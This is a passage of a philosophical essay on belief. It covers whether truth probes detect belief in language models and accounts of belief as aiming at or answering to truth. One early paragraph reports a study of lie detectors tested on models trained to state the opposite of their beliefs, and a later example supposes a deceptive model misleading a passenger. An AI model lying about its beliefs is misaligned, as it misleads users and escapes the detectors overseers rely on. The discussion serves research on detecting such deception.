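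People also change their minds during conversations, so this alone doesn't show that the probe was measuring something other than belief. But when Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. They interpret this as role-play rather than a change in the model's beliefs. Plainly fictional stories had a much smaller effect, even on similar topics, so it seems to matter that the model has been given a part to play.

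One proposed explanation is that language models may have a truth direction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so tracking which kind of text they are processing helps them predict what comes next. This may also help to explain the reversals. A truth direction that developed for this purpose could well follow what counts as true in the current conversation, which in an encyclopedia article is the same as what is true.

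Whether this disqualifies the mark depends on how stable a belief has to be. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether their criteria should include stability over time, but suggest it might be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information within a single conversation. In these experiments, the mark does seem to remain stable for general facts. For other propositions, an investigator could say that the probe detects what the model's current character believes, but people who want to detect lies usually want to know what the model believes apart from any character.

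Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. He verified the beliefs separately, from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Four detectors, two of them probes, had done well on 31 other models that he prompted to lie, and they did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the performance of the probes and of a detector based on output probabilities dropped sharply. Only the detector that judged the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. That result partly reflects how Cooney chose the beliefs, since he could verify only those that showed up in written reasoning. Experiments that apply probes to implanted facts also need independent evidence of belief.

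### From information to use

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle for deciding what an internal state represents. Information principles are based on what causes the state. For example, a unit that is active when and only when there are cats in the picture represents cats. Use principles are based on what the state does. If strengthening the state makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is also evidence that it represents cats. A probe alone provides only the first kind of evidence. Correlations are easy to find in thousands of numbers, and a model might not use the one a probe has found.

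To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Chalmers's example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They found that they could use a probe to detect from the network's activations whether there was a black tile on a given square. When they altered the activations to represent a white tile instead, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar experiment on truth by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether a statement was true. Marks and Tegmark replaced the activations that seemed to encode truth with ones that seemed to encode falsity, or the reverse, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed.

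The mark of truth that is most uniform across subjects may be one that the model doesn't rely on. Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along each of the directions they had found in it while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one domain made correct answers slightly more probable relative to incorrect ones, by about 5% on average. The general direction, which worked best as a detector across subjects, made them about 7% less probable. These effects are small, though, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may mix information about facts with information about flattery. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

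Even if a model represents a proposition and the proposition clearly affects its output, the model may not believe it. Chalmers points out that a system in which the content "Australians are unsuccessful" is active could be treating it as a fact, a goal, a probability or a supposition. He therefore thinks researchers need to identify a system's attitudes as well as the concepts and propositions active in it. He would like them to build a "thought logger", a program that records these attitudes and their contents over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 in the proposition that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. Present methods cannot yet do this. Each ordinary probe tests for one property or proposition chosen in advance, and it isn't obvious how to train a probe for goals, since that would require independent information about the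 system's goals.

A probe for truth has this problem too, even though it looks for a mark of truth and not just for a content, because supposing something also involves treating it as true. A model working out that the match will be cancelled if it rains may mark "it is raining" as true for a few steps and then stop. To tell whether the model believes this or only supposes it, we would have to check whether it attaches an "if" to its conclusions, as with the clerk and his timetable.

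This is why Herrmann and Levinstein require the model to use the mark "in a role appropriate for belief". That role is causal, and it is hard to specify. A mark for grammatical number is easier to test. After the word "People", a model should predict "are", and if we change the mark from plural to singular, it should predict "is". Belief has no equally simple rule, because what a system does with a belief depends on its other beliefs and its goals. Suppose two models both mark it as true that the 8:15 is late, but one is honest and the other is trying to deceive a passenger. If we reverse the mark, the honest model will tell her something false, and the deceptive one will accidentally tell her the truth. We could predict both results only if we already knew which model was trying to deceive her.

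## Belief as having truth as its goal or function

Many philosophers think that believing differs from supposing in its purpose, and they usually sum this up by saying that belief aims at truth. The clerk who supposes that the 8:15 is late treats this as true for the sake of a calculation, and it doesn't matter to the calculation whether the train really is late. The woman on the platform who believes that the train is late treats this as true only because, as far as she can tell, it is.

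### Williams's phrase and Moore's paradox

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "beliefs aim at truth" in *Deciding to believe* (1973). He used it for three facts: that we assess beliefs as true or false, that to believe p is to believe that p is true, and that saying "I believe that p" is a qualified way of claiming that p is true. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, objects that these facts don't amount to an aim, since the first two also hold for supposing. The third looks more like a result of belief's aiming at truth than like the aim itself. Even then it is puzzling, because someone who says "she believes that the train is late" makes no claim about the train, although her belief also aims at truth. Later philosophers kept Williams's phrase but generally use it for a single feature that makes a state a belief.

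Williams connected his remark about "I believe" with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "It is raining but I do not believe it" sounds absurd, yet it could easily be true. It would not sound odd if a friend said the same of the speaker, or if the speaker said it of her past self. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the absurdity might arise if belief aims at truth. Someone who asserts something commits herself to its truth, and believing it would involve a similar commitment. The speaker therefore takes on a commitment when she says that it is raining and disowns it when she says that she doesn't believe it. The explanation also covers someone who only thinks the sentence, since judging that it is raining commits her too.

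Explaining Moore's paradox may not require the claim that belief aims at truth. Williams also held that asserting p is the most basic way to express the belief that p. If he was right, a speaker who says that it is raining expresses the belief she then says she lacks, which would be odd even if belief did not aim at truth. The paradox therefore gives the truth-aiming account only weak support.

### Why can't people believe at will?

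Williams used the aim of belief to explain why nobody can acquire a belief just by deciding to. People can do it indirectly. You can come to believe that the lights are on by switching them on, and Pascal advised would-be Christians to keep pious company and go to mass. Similarly, people can't blush at will, but they can make themselves blush by doing something embarrassing. Williams thought the inability to blush at will was just a fact about how humans are made, whereas believing at will was impossible in principle.

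Suppose that a nervous speaker could simply will herself to believe that her audience likes her, regardless of whether it does. Williams doubts that she could seriously think of the result beforehand as a belief, since a belief is supposed to represent reality. Afterwards, she could not regard it as something she takes to be true while knowing that she had willed it, so each time she succeeded, she would have to think that she hadn't. But Williams says that anyone with this ability would have to know that she had it, and it is hard to see how the speaker could know this.

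Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, rejects both halves of the argument. Before willing a belief, a person can coherently think that she is about to delude herself and that she wants to. To show that she could also know about her ability, Bennett imagines a community called Credam, whose members can will themselves to believe things for which they already have some evidence, and then forget having done so. If someone later tells a Credamite what she has done, she either rejects the claim or, usually, loses the willed belief and then remembers having willed it. Every Credamite therefore knows that she sometimes believes at will, but she can never identify a belief she currently holds as an example.

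Bennett also points out that the argument proves too much. It depends only on the speaker having acquired her belief without evidence, so it would also rule out acquiring beliefs through hypnosis, which Williams thought was possible. It is also not clear that people must give up a belief when they can't connect it with evidence. Pieper (1997) observes in *Self-Knowledge in "Deciding to Believe"* that we see nothing strange in someone who keeps a belief after she has forgotten her reasons for it. Most people who believe that Lima is the capital of Peru could not say how they came to believe it.

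Williams also argued from perception. He claimed that our concept of belief about the world includes the idea that people can come to believe p because p is so and their senses are working. A state that someone could produce at will would have no regular connection with her surroundings, so it would not be a belief. Bennett agrees that beliefs about the world must usually come from the senses. But he sees no reason to deny that a few exceptions could count as beliefs because of how they combine with the person's desires and other beliefs.

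Bennett still thinks that Williams's conclusion is right, and he presents his paper as an account of his failure to explain it. If believers literally had an aim, that would explain it. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, compares this to shooting at a goal. A player offered $1 million to shoot at the goal by deliberately throwing the ball into the stands can't do it, because once he stops trying to reach the goal he is no longer shooting at it. Similarly, if believing a proposition requires aiming to treat it as true only if it is true, then nobody can believe something while knowingly ignoring whether it is true.

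A rule that beliefs ought to be true would not by itself explain this difficulty, because false assertions are incorrect too, and people lie at will. But Bergamaschi Ganapini (2020) argues in *No Epistemic Norm or Aim Needed* that the way conscious reasoning works explains the difficulty more simply, without giving belief an aim.

### Whose aim is it?

The best-known account is David Velleman's. He holds that to believe a proposition is to accept it with the aim of accepting only what is true. Supposing and imagining also involve acceptance, but without this aim. The account allows for false beliefs, since someone can aim at truth and miss, as an archer can miss a target.

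The aim of truth can be the believer's own. A juror who listens to two witnesses may intend to accept that the defendant was at the scene only if he really was. But she also believes that one of the witnesses is wearing a hat because she saw it, without forming any intention about it. Most beliefs are like this one, so Velleman allows the aim to belong to a cognitive system inside the believer. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* says that natural selection, education or both may have designed this system to make sure that she accepts only truths.

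Rosen objects that states other than belief can meet these conditions. A history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible, and the pupil tries to imagine only what happened. Her imagining has the right aim, but it is not belief. Similarly, our visual system presumably evolved to show us things mostly as they are, yet someone can see a straight stick in water as bent without believing that it is. Velleman could reply that forming mental images, or having something look a certain way, is not a kind of acceptance. That seems plausible, but it makes his account depend heavily on the notion of acceptance, and his critics dispute his definition of it.

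Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen gives priority to the person's aim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared believing to concealing in 2006. Putting a key under a doormat counts as concealing it only if the person's goal is that someone will not find it. Similarly, believing p in the primary sense is accepting p for the purpose of getting its truth or falsity right. A state that nobody formed on purpose can still count as a belief if it is to some degree conducive to the aim of someone setting out to form a belief. The juror's view about the hat can count as a belief in this way, although she never meant to form one.

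This makes the great majority of beliefs count as beliefs only because of their relation to a few deliberate ones. It also seems to count too many states as beliefs. The way things look to us is a state of mind that is very useful to anyone who wants to form true beliefs about her surroundings, but the bent look of the stick is no more a belief on this account than on Velleman's. Steglich-Petersen, in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, takes a position closer to Velleman's. He says that mechanisms that work without the person's intentions can also realise the aim if they share certain features with intentional aims.

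### Truth as a biological function

One can also say that beliefs have a function, without appealing to the person's intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes views of this type to Alexander Bird and Conor McHugh, and notes that some philosophers read Ruth Millikan's work similarly.

On the biological version, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why it exists now. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but pumping is their function because it helped animals survive and reproduce. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but is failing to perform it. Suppose our ancestors had a mechanism that produced inner states in response to their surroundings, and that it spread because these states helped them find water and avoid cliffs when the states matched the world. Being true would then be the function of these states. A false belief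 would still be a belief, just as a failing heart is still a heart. Toddlers and animals could have beliefs too, since inheriting the mechanism doesn't require having the concept of truth.

A definition based on ancestry excludes believers who have no ancestors. Rosen imagines a world that began, with people already in it, only 15 years ago. They have had time to form thoughts about things around them, but natural selection has not had time to shape anything. They surely seem to have beliefs. A defender of the biological version could insist that they don't, but then someone who knew everything about how these people think and behave would still need to know their origins to tell whether they believed anything.

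Selection may also have favoured falsehood. Suppose that a shadow passes over a rabbit, and the probability that it belongs to a hawk is p. Running away when there is no hawk costs the rabbit 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is one costs the equivalent of 100. Running is better on average when

100p > 1 − p,

that is, when p is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. Selection would therefore favour rabbits that run from shadows that are nearly always harmless. If a rabbit that runs believes there is a hawk, its ancestors passed on a mechanism that mostly produces false beliefs. However, a rabbit with an accurate credence of 2% would run too, and it would not be mistaken about anything. We can't tell from the running alone which of these descriptions is right.

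Human examples are harder to explain away. People tend to overestimate their own popularity, for instance, and this may have benefited them. Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, accepts that evolution has given us processes that form beliefs without tracking truth but have advantages such as speed and a positive self-image. Velleman responds that other mechanisms can influence a belief as long as a truth-seeking mechanism also helps to govern it. Someone who overestimates her popularity will usually still notice at some point if nobody comes to her parties.

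### Can a believer trade truth for money?

Owens agrees that an aim would explain a good deal about belief if belief had one. He objects that belief behaves quite differently from guessing, which certainly does aim at truth.

Owens defines aiming at truth so that it could apply to either believing or guessing. On his definition, guessing that p aims at truth if anyone who guesses that p does so with the purpose of guessing it only if it is true. Guessing seems to meet this condition. A man who knows that he is nowhere near seven feet tall might be offered $1 million to guess that he is exactly that height. He can say the words "I guess that I am seven feet tall", but he can't sincerely make the guess. A good guess also depends on evidence. Owens calls it silly to guess that 98% of Americans voted in the last presidential election, and reasonable to guess that it will rain in Manchester within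 two weeks.

But people weigh the aim of guessing right against their other aims. Suppose that a quizmaster offers a contestant $1 million for the correct answer to a yes-or-no question about the world's population, and she has no evidence either way. A guess is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

on average, and silence is worth nothing, so she should guess. She should guess even if her chance of being right is only one in a thousand. Yet if the prize were for holding a correct belief, she would still have no business believing either answer. The reasonable thing would be to stay agnostic, however large the prize.

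Owens finds it incredible that believers simply care more about avoiding error than guessers do, because no sane person cares more about avoiding a false belief about population figures than about a 50% chance of winning a million dollars. Avoiding error also cannot be a believer's only aim, since she could achieve that by believing nothing. The relevant aims could be limited to a special few, such as avoiding error and having views on a wide range of subjects, but Owens doubts that we can separate these from practical concerns, because how much it matters to have a view about something depends on what else we care about. And if most of our aims were irrelevant to what we should believe, it would be harder to explain why we should follow the rules of evidence, which is one of the things the aim was supposed to explain.

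We can also control guessing in a way that we can't control believing. The contestant can tell herself that time is running out and make a guess. A stamp collector looking for a Penny Black, the first postage stamp, can decide that she has checked enough documents and buy the stamp in front of her. But nobody can make herself believe something by deciding that she has thought about it for long enough.

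Shah and Velleman answer the point about control by distinguishing acts from states. A guess is something we do, whereas a belief is a state we are in, so we would expect to control our guesses more directly. But judging is also an act. Shah and Velleman say that affirming something in one's mind counts as judging it only if one is trying to get its truth or falsity right. A guesser is trying to do that too. Yet the contestant can guess "yes" for the money but can't judge that the answer is yes, so the difference between acts and states doesn't explain the difference between belief and guessing.

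Steglich-Petersen has argued that people can in fact weigh the aim of belief against other aims. They can do so, for example, when deciding whether to take up a question. A busy person may reasonably decide not to find out how many people live in Brazil. But once she tries to settle the question, a reward for one of the answers doesn't help her, because choosing an answer for the reward isn't aiming at the truth. In *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, he adds that people need not have deliberated about the aim before taking it up.

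This partly meets the objection, but Owens had already set aside decisions about whether to gather evidence or think about it. He asks how much evidence is enough once it is in, and a guesser, unlike a believer, can take the prize into account in answering that. Thomas Kelly raises the related difficulty that people form beliefs even when they would much rather not. A woman who has recorded a football match and is trying to avoid the result will believe the score if she overhears it on the train. She wasn't aiming to get the score right, because she hoped to have no view on it.

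The biological version handles both cases better. Nobody expects a digestive system to stop working in return for a reward, and a mechanism whose function is to track truth will process an overheard score whatever its owner would prefer. But this version explains less. Owens insists that talk of a purpose is an empty metaphor unless the purpose works as purposes usually do. If truth is only the goal of a mechanism inside the contestant, she is not trying to achieve it, and we can't use it to explain why she ought to follow the evidence as the collector ought to check her stamps.

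Another suggestion is that belief aims at knowledge. That is a more demanding goal than truth, so it might explain why believing requires more evidence than guessing. Owens once proposed this but came to think it begs the question. To know something, one must believe it reasonably, so we couldn't say what the goal is without first knowing how much evidence a reasonable belief requires.

### Transparency and Shah's dilemma

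In an example from Shah and Velleman, a president says that another country is hiding weapons of mass destruction. Listeners who ask themselves whether to believe this at once find themselves considering whether the country is hiding such weapons. Shah calls this feature of deliberation transparency, meaning that the question whether to believe p gives way to the question whether p. The question whether to suppose p doesn't give way like this, since someone can decide to suppose that a train is late without looking into whether it is.

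A person who asks whether to believe p seems to move immediately to asking whether p is true. Shah (2003) argues in *How Truth Governs Belief* that if truth were an optional goal, a person who discovered that p was true would need a further premise, such as that it is good to believe truths, before concluding that she should believe p, but no one needs such a premise.

Shah's dilemma for Velleman's original account starts from wishful thinking. Suppose a father believes his daughter is innocent of a theft, largely because he couldn't bear it if she were guilty. This is a real belief, so the truth-seeking regulation that makes a state a belief must be weak enough to allow other influences. But if the concept of belief requires only this weak regulation, then someone deliberating about what to believe should be able to count comfort as one consideration among others, as long as she also gives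 some weight to the evidence, and transparency means that she can't. If the regulation is strong enough to shut out comfort, it explains transparency, but then the father's attitude no longer counts as a belief.

Velleman was persuaded, and he and Shah now hold that the concept of belief also includes a standard of correctness. This standard guides people only when they use the concept in deliberation.

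Steglich-Petersen thinks that the dilemma rests on a mistake about transparency. He says that a person can ask whether to believe something and consider matters other than its truth. He imagines Bob, who is troubled by death and wonders whether believing in an afterlife might be a good idea even though he has no evidence of one. Bob may conclude that it would be, but he can't form the belief directly on that basis. Steglich-Petersen therefore restates transparency as the claim that a person can consciously decide whether to believe p, in a way that leads directly to a belief, only on the basis of considerations that she *takes* to be relevant to whether p is true. She may be wrong about their relevance, like someone who comes to believe in God because of a cross-shaped mark on toast.

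Exactly the same restriction applies to someone who asks whether p is true and does not think about belief at all. Steglich-Petersen explains this by a general principle about aims:

It is impossible to do something with a certain aim while being aware that doing it will not further that aim.

Deciding whether p is true involves the aim of getting it right, so nobody can decide whether p is true on grounds that she knows have nothing to do with its truth. Similarly, if a man says that he rolls over in bed twice every morning for the good of his health, and also that he knows it does his health no good, we doubt that he means both. The principle rules out only what people do knowingly. A father judging his daughter's case can be influenced by a wish as long as he doesn't realise it, and no doubt he thinks he has judged the case fairly.

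Steglich-Petersen then argues that in typical examples of transparency, "whether to believe p" is just another way of saying "whether p". Bob reads one forecast of sunshine for the Costa Brava and another of cloud, and says he doesn't know what to believe. He only wants to know what the weather is like, so he starts checking which forecaster is more reliable. When Bob thinks about the afterlife, however, he really is asking about belief, and his question doesn't immediately turn into one about truth.

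This reply shows that weak regulation and transparency are compatible. It also removes some of the support for the truth-aiming account, because on this reply the aim that explains transparency belongs to the activity of finding out whether p, not to belief. Steglich-Petersen welcomes this, since it allows him to adopt a weaker version of the claim that belief aims at truth. The reply is less successful in Bob's case. Bob is trying to acquire a belief in an afterlife, not to find out whether there is one. The principle about aims implies only that he can't acquire the belief by a method he knows to be useless. It does not explain why reflecting on the comfort of a belief should be a useless way to acquire it, which is what Williams was trying to explain.

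Nicole Dular and Nikki Fortier's evolutionary explanation of transparency also faces Shah's dilemma. In *Debunking Doxastic Transparency*, Sullivan-Bissett (2022) objects that it treats our belief-forming mechanisms as aimed solely at truth, which doesn't fit the wider range of ways people form beliefs.

Some beliefs seem to be regulated for truth only weakly, if at all. In *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017) draw on experiments in which people who read stories formed beliefs about the real world from them, even after a warning that the stories might contain falsehoods. They argue that such beliefs are a problem for the view that belief aims at truth. For example, a reader might come to believe that a mushroom is safe to eat because a character in a novel eats it, although she knows that novelists make things up.

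Its defenders could say that the reader would change her mind if she looked the mushroom up. Steglich-Petersen similarly suggests, as a minimum, that we would find it hard to think of an attitude as a belief if it persisted despite sufficiently obvious evidence that its content was false. By this test, the father believes that his daughter is innocent if he would give up the idea after seeing a film of her taking the money. The clerk doesn't believe that the train is late, since he can keep supposing it after the train has arrived on time. But a passenger who merely guesses that the train is late will also drop her guess when she sees it arrive on time.

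## Belief as answering to a standard of truth

Having a goal does not by itself give anyone a reason to reach it. Whiting, in *Truth*, gives the example of Augustus, who aims to gorge himself on chocolate. It doesn't follow that he should, or that it would be correct for him to do so. If truth were only a goal of belief, it would be unclear why a false belief is a mistake and not just an unsuccessful attempt at something. Many philosophers therefore start from the standard itself:

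A belief is correct if and only if its content is true.

They add that being subject to this standard is part of what belief is. Ralph Wedgwood, who defended this view in 2002, treats "beliefs aim at truth" as a metaphor for it. The standard seems to set belief apart from many other attitudes. If spiders are harmless, it is correct to believe that they are harmless, but not to fear that they are harmless.

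Wedgwood compares the standard with the rules of chess. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the comparison, chess is partly defined by the rules that apply to its players. Pushing a piece across a board counts as a move only if we can assess it by those rules. Similarly, a state of mind counts as a belief only if we can assess it as correct when true and incorrect when false.

False beliefs are still beliefs, so the comparison needs care. Wilkinson (2014) uses chess to discuss whether delusions are beliefs, and distinguishes two ways of going wrong. A player who lets her opponent take her queen for nothing has made a bad move, but if she moves her bishop like a rook, she hasn't made a chess move at all. If the standard of truth worked like the rule for bishops, nobody could have a false belief. Wedgwood's view requires only that the standard be in force, not that every belief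 meet it. Similarly, a chess rule still applies to a player who breaks it. Her opponent can tell her to put the bishop back, but only because they are playing chess. A toddler who slides the same bishop straight across the board breaks no rule. Belief differs from chess, however, in that the rules of chess apply to players because they have agreed to play, while nobody agrees to be a believer.

### Shah and Velleman's combined account

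Shah and Velleman treat regulation for truth and the standard of correctness as separate parts of the concept of belief, because the way something is regulated does not always determine how it ought to turn out. On their account, someone who conceives of a state as a belief does two things:

- She conceives of it as a regarding-as-true that is regulated for truth. This means that it tends to form in response to evidence, to grow stronger with more evidence and to disappear when the evidence turns against it. Wishes can influence it as well.
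- She applies to it the standard of being correct if and only if it is true.

On their view, applying the standard to a state is like adopting a policy, and does not describe the state any further. Someone who applies it to a state of her own becomes disposed to keep the state if its content is true and drop it if not. If she applies it to someone else's state, she becomes disposed to approve or criticise on the same basis.

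Shah and Velleman support this with cases in which the facts don't seem to settle whether an attitude is a belief. In one, a philosopher has long regarded a colleague as an adversary, and her view of him has survived several chances to refute it. It might be a belief or a useful fantasy that spurs her to work harder. They think no further fact could settle which it is, so she has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth.

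People have similar freedom in more ordinary cases. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234 may say that she won't believe it until she has checked. She is treating the total as a hypothesis, and it is permissible to hold a false hypothesis while testing it. The stakes can reasonably affect the choice. It may be sensible to believe that there is a predator in the shadows, but only to suspect that one has proved a famous mathematical conjecture. Other people can still question how someone classifies his own states. If a man says he believes that his cough is nothing serious, but keeps taking his temperature and reading about lung cancer, his friends may doubt that he believes it.

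Only half of this account describes the believer, and the other half concerns the attitude of whoever attributes the belief. This matters to anyone who wants to use the account as a specification. Shah and Velleman suspect that psychologists who study belief are really studying regarding-as-true that is regulated for truth, and that we usually mean the same thing when we explain behaviour.

Shah and Velleman add the standard mainly because it would explain transparency, the way the question whether to believe p gives way to the question whether p. Toribio (2013), in *Is There an 'Ought' in Belief?*, objects that it does not explain this, because people can knowingly break the norms of other practices, as liars do with assertion. Shah and Velleman hold that nobody can genuinely apply the norm of truth to an attitude while trying only to satisfy some unrelated norm. But a liar seems to do something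 very similar. If belief is different, something other than having a standard must explain the difference.

### Ought we to believe every truth?

The word "correct" doesn't tell us what anyone should do. The simplest way to turn the standard into a norm is this:

One ought to believe p if and only if p is true.

A requirement to believe every truth demands too much. Engel (2005) asks in *Truth and the Aim of Belief* why he should believe that there are 235,451 blades of grass in his garden, even if there are. Other truths are too complicated for anyone to believe, such as Whiting's example of the whole truth about the size and mass of every grain of sand on every beach in Cornwall. If people are obliged to do only what they can, nobody is obliged to believe that.

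The norm also demands too little. If the 8:15 is on time, the norm does not oblige the woman on the platform to believe that the train is late, but it does not forbid her to believe it either. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi raised this problem in 2007. A possible solution is to apply "ought" to the whole condition, so that one ought to make sure that one believes p if and only if p is true. Toribio points out that even if the train is late, we could then no longer infer that anyone ought to believe it. A woman who wrongly believes that the train is late could even comply by delaying it.

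Bykvist and Hattiangadi also showed that the norm breaks down for propositions that can be true but that nobody can truly believe. Roy Sorensen calls these blindspots. For example, let q be the proposition that

it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining.

This could easily be true, for instance of a remote island at night. If it is, then according to the norm everyone ought to believe q. But anyone who believes q must believe both of its parts, including that it is raining. That belief makes the second part of q false, and so makes q false. The believer is then no longer obliged to believe q, so the obligation can exist only as long as nobody fulfils it.

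Whiting replaces the obligation with a permission:

One may believe p if and only if p is true.

This norm forbids false beliefs but doesn't require anyone to learn trivial truths, such as the number of blades of grass. The truth about Cornish sand is no longer a problem either, because we can be permitted to believe something even if we are unable to. One objection is that some people can't help believing a falsehood, like Whiting's imagined Mulder, who can't stop believing in aliens although there are none. Whiting replies that being unable to meet an obligation doesn't cancel it. For example, Scrooge still ought to raise his employees' pay, even if he is psychologically incapable of it.

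Whiting also argues that permission fits the way we criticise people. Holly is wrong if she believes that Spielberg directed *Days of Heaven*, but she isn't wrong if she has no belief about who directed *Late Spring*. A driving instructor in the UK ought to believe that people there drive on the left, but that is because of her job. Whiting compares beliefs with a map of the London Underground, which would be a bad map if it put Waterloo on the Victoria line but not if it left out Chicago.

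Blindspots still cause trouble for this norm. If q is true, we may believe it, but anyone who does so ends up with a false belief, which the norm forbids. Whiting admits that there is something "rather fishy" about such a permission. He once restricted the norm to propositions that people can believe truly, but now thinks this looks ad hoc. He then considers Sorensen's explanation that nobody can believe a blindspot because doing so would commit them to inconsistent beliefs.

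A weaker norm avoids the problem:

One may believe p only if p is true.

This rule only forbids false beliefs and never gives anyone permission to believe anything. It therefore forbids believing q, since that belief would be false if anyone had it. However, a person who believed nothing would comply with the rule perfectly. Shah and Velleman offer a way to address this problem. They agree that correctness permits us to hold true beliefs without requiring it, but they add that someone deliberating about whether to believe p has committed herself to believing it if that would be correct.

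Blindspots are a problem only when philosophers turn the original standard into a rule about which beliefs to form. The standard itself applies to beliefs that people actually have, and any belief that q would be incorrect.

### Can the standard guide anyone?

If the standard is only a way of assessing beliefs and not a rule, some critics would say that it is not really a norm. In *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, McHugh and Whiting report the objection that calling true beliefs "correct" merely sorts them into a category, as one might sort keys by whether they fit a lock. A defender can reply that we criticise people who go on believing something against the evidence, which suggests that they have violated a norm. Alternatively, true belief might be valuable, in which case we have some reason to seek it.

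Glüer and Wikforss argue that no norm of truth could govern belief, because a norm has to be able to guide people. A driver can follow a speed limit by checking her speed and then slowing down. Suppose the woman on the platform tries to follow the rule that she may believe the 8:15 is late only if it is late. To apply the rule, she must first find out whether the train is late. But once she has found out, she already has a belief about it, so the rule can't guide her in forming one.

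One reply is that the norm of truth guides people indirectly, through another norm such as "believe only what the evidence supports". The woman can look at the departure board before she has decided whether the train is late. But to apply this norm she has to judge that the board supports the claim that it is late, and that judgment is also a belief. If she had to apply the norm to every belief, she would need another judgment about her evidence for that judgment, and so on. She must therefore form some beliefs by responding to what she sees, without applying the norm.

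Shah and Velleman consider a similar objection to their own account. They reply that a person who is deliberating does what the standard requires just by asking whether p, using methods she thinks tend to lead to the truth. She doesn't have to ask whether p is true and then apply a rule to the answer. They accept that this makes the pursuit of truth indirect, and that she must already have some beliefs about which methods are reliable, so nobody's first beliefs could have come from deliberating about what to believe.

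A different reply is that we can follow a norm without consulting it. McHugh and Whiting suggest that a norm can guide someone who never thinks about it, if having internalised it causes her to form beliefs that conform to it. Fluent speakers seem to follow rules of grammar in this way. This reply deserves to be taken seriously, but we then have to explain how a person who has internalised the norm differs from one who simply responds to evidence. The most obvious difference is that the first would see a false belief of her own as a mistake. A toddler who looks for milk in an empty cup and then gives up may not see anything as a mistake.

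### Do norms govern belief or make it what it is?

Norms could govern belief without being part of what belief is. Traffic laws govern cars, but we can explain what a car is without mentioning the law. Rosen describes a similar picture of belief, in which facts that involve no norms determine what people believe, and norms then apply to those beliefs.

Wedgwood rejects this picture and argues that the standard is part of the essence of belief. He infers this from the claim that, necessarily, all true beliefs are correct and all false ones incorrect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections to both the claim and the inference. The inference is the weaker of the two, because a thing can have a property necessarily without that property being part of what the thing is. In Kit Fine's example, Socrates necessarily belongs to the set that contains only him, but belonging to a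 set is no part of what it is to be Socrates. McHugh and Whiting similarly argue that even if we necessarily ought to promote pleasure, it doesn't follow that pleasure is normative by nature.

Wedgwood also argues from believers' dispositions. A state is a belief only if the person is disposed to treat it rationally in some ways, for instance by drawing obvious conclusions from it. But a perfectly rational being could have beliefs without any irrational dispositions. This suggests that only rational dispositions are essential to belief, and "rational" is a normative word.

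One could reply by listing the dispositions without using that word. Suppose the list includes a disposition to believe that a train is late when the departure board shows a delay. Believing this isn't rational for someone who knows the board is broken or showing yesterday's trains. We could add these exceptions, but there will always be others. Wedgwood thinks we could cover them all only by adding "unless something defeats her reason for believing it", which is normative again. If he is right, nobody could completely specify belief in purely descriptive terms, though a system might still acquire the right dispositions by learning. McHugh and Whiting leave open whether he is right. They add that even a complete descriptive list might show only that the normative facts about belief reduce to descriptive ones.

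Glüer and Wikforss think the normative part is unnecessary. They imagine a "wild man" whose states have no evidential or logical connections with one another and never make sense of what he does. If a state can be a belief merely because it ought to respond to evidence, he could have as many beliefs as anyone else. Shah and Velleman avoid this result by requiring that beliefs actually be regulated for truth. But Glüer and Wikforss reply that if belief has a distinctive descriptive role, that role is enough to distinguish it from other attitudes, so the norm is redundant.

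This is a strong objection to using the standard to pick out beliefs, but it doesn't show that the standard is false, or that we could understand belief fully without it. Papineau thinks that philosophers can coherently formulate a norm of truth, but he sees no need for a special kind of normativity that belongs to belief. On his view, the value of true beliefs comes from personal values. The woman on the platform, for example, has reason to want a true belief about the 8:15 because she wants to reach the coast.

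### Knowledge as the standard

Guesses, like beliefs, are correct if and only if they are true, so the standard of truth does not distinguish the two. Engel concludes that belief has to meet a more demanding standard, which is knowledge. His version of the norm is that one should believe p only if, for all one knows, p. Taken literally, this is too weak, since for all a quiz contestant knows, either answer could be right. Whiting gives a clearer version, which he does not endorse:

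One may believe p if and only if one knows that p.

False beliefs would still be incorrect, because nobody can know something false, but so would some true beliefs. Suppose that the stranger who guesses that the 8:15 is late comes to believe his guess, and the train is late. His belief is correct by the standard of truth but not by the standard of knowledge. The standard of knowledge might also explain why the woman with one lottery ticket in ten thousand doesn't believe that she will lose. She very probably will lose, but many people would say that she doesn't know it.

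The change would also affect whether we explain belief or knowledge first. Owens thought that appealing to knowledge begs the question, because knowing something involves believing it. Engel avoids this by following Timothy Williamson in treating knowledge as basic and explaining belief in terms of it. On this view, to believe p is to treat p as if one knew it. We can then state the standard without first defining belief, but we still lack an account of how much evidence knowledge requires.

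The knowledge norm has its own problem as a rule for forming beliefs. If knowing something involves believing it, a person who has not made up her mind about p does not know that p, so the norm would never allow her to start believing it. Like the standard of truth, the norm works better for assessing beliefs that people already have. But it would make assessment harder, because an examiner would have to find out how a system arrived at each belief as well as check the belief against a list of right answers.

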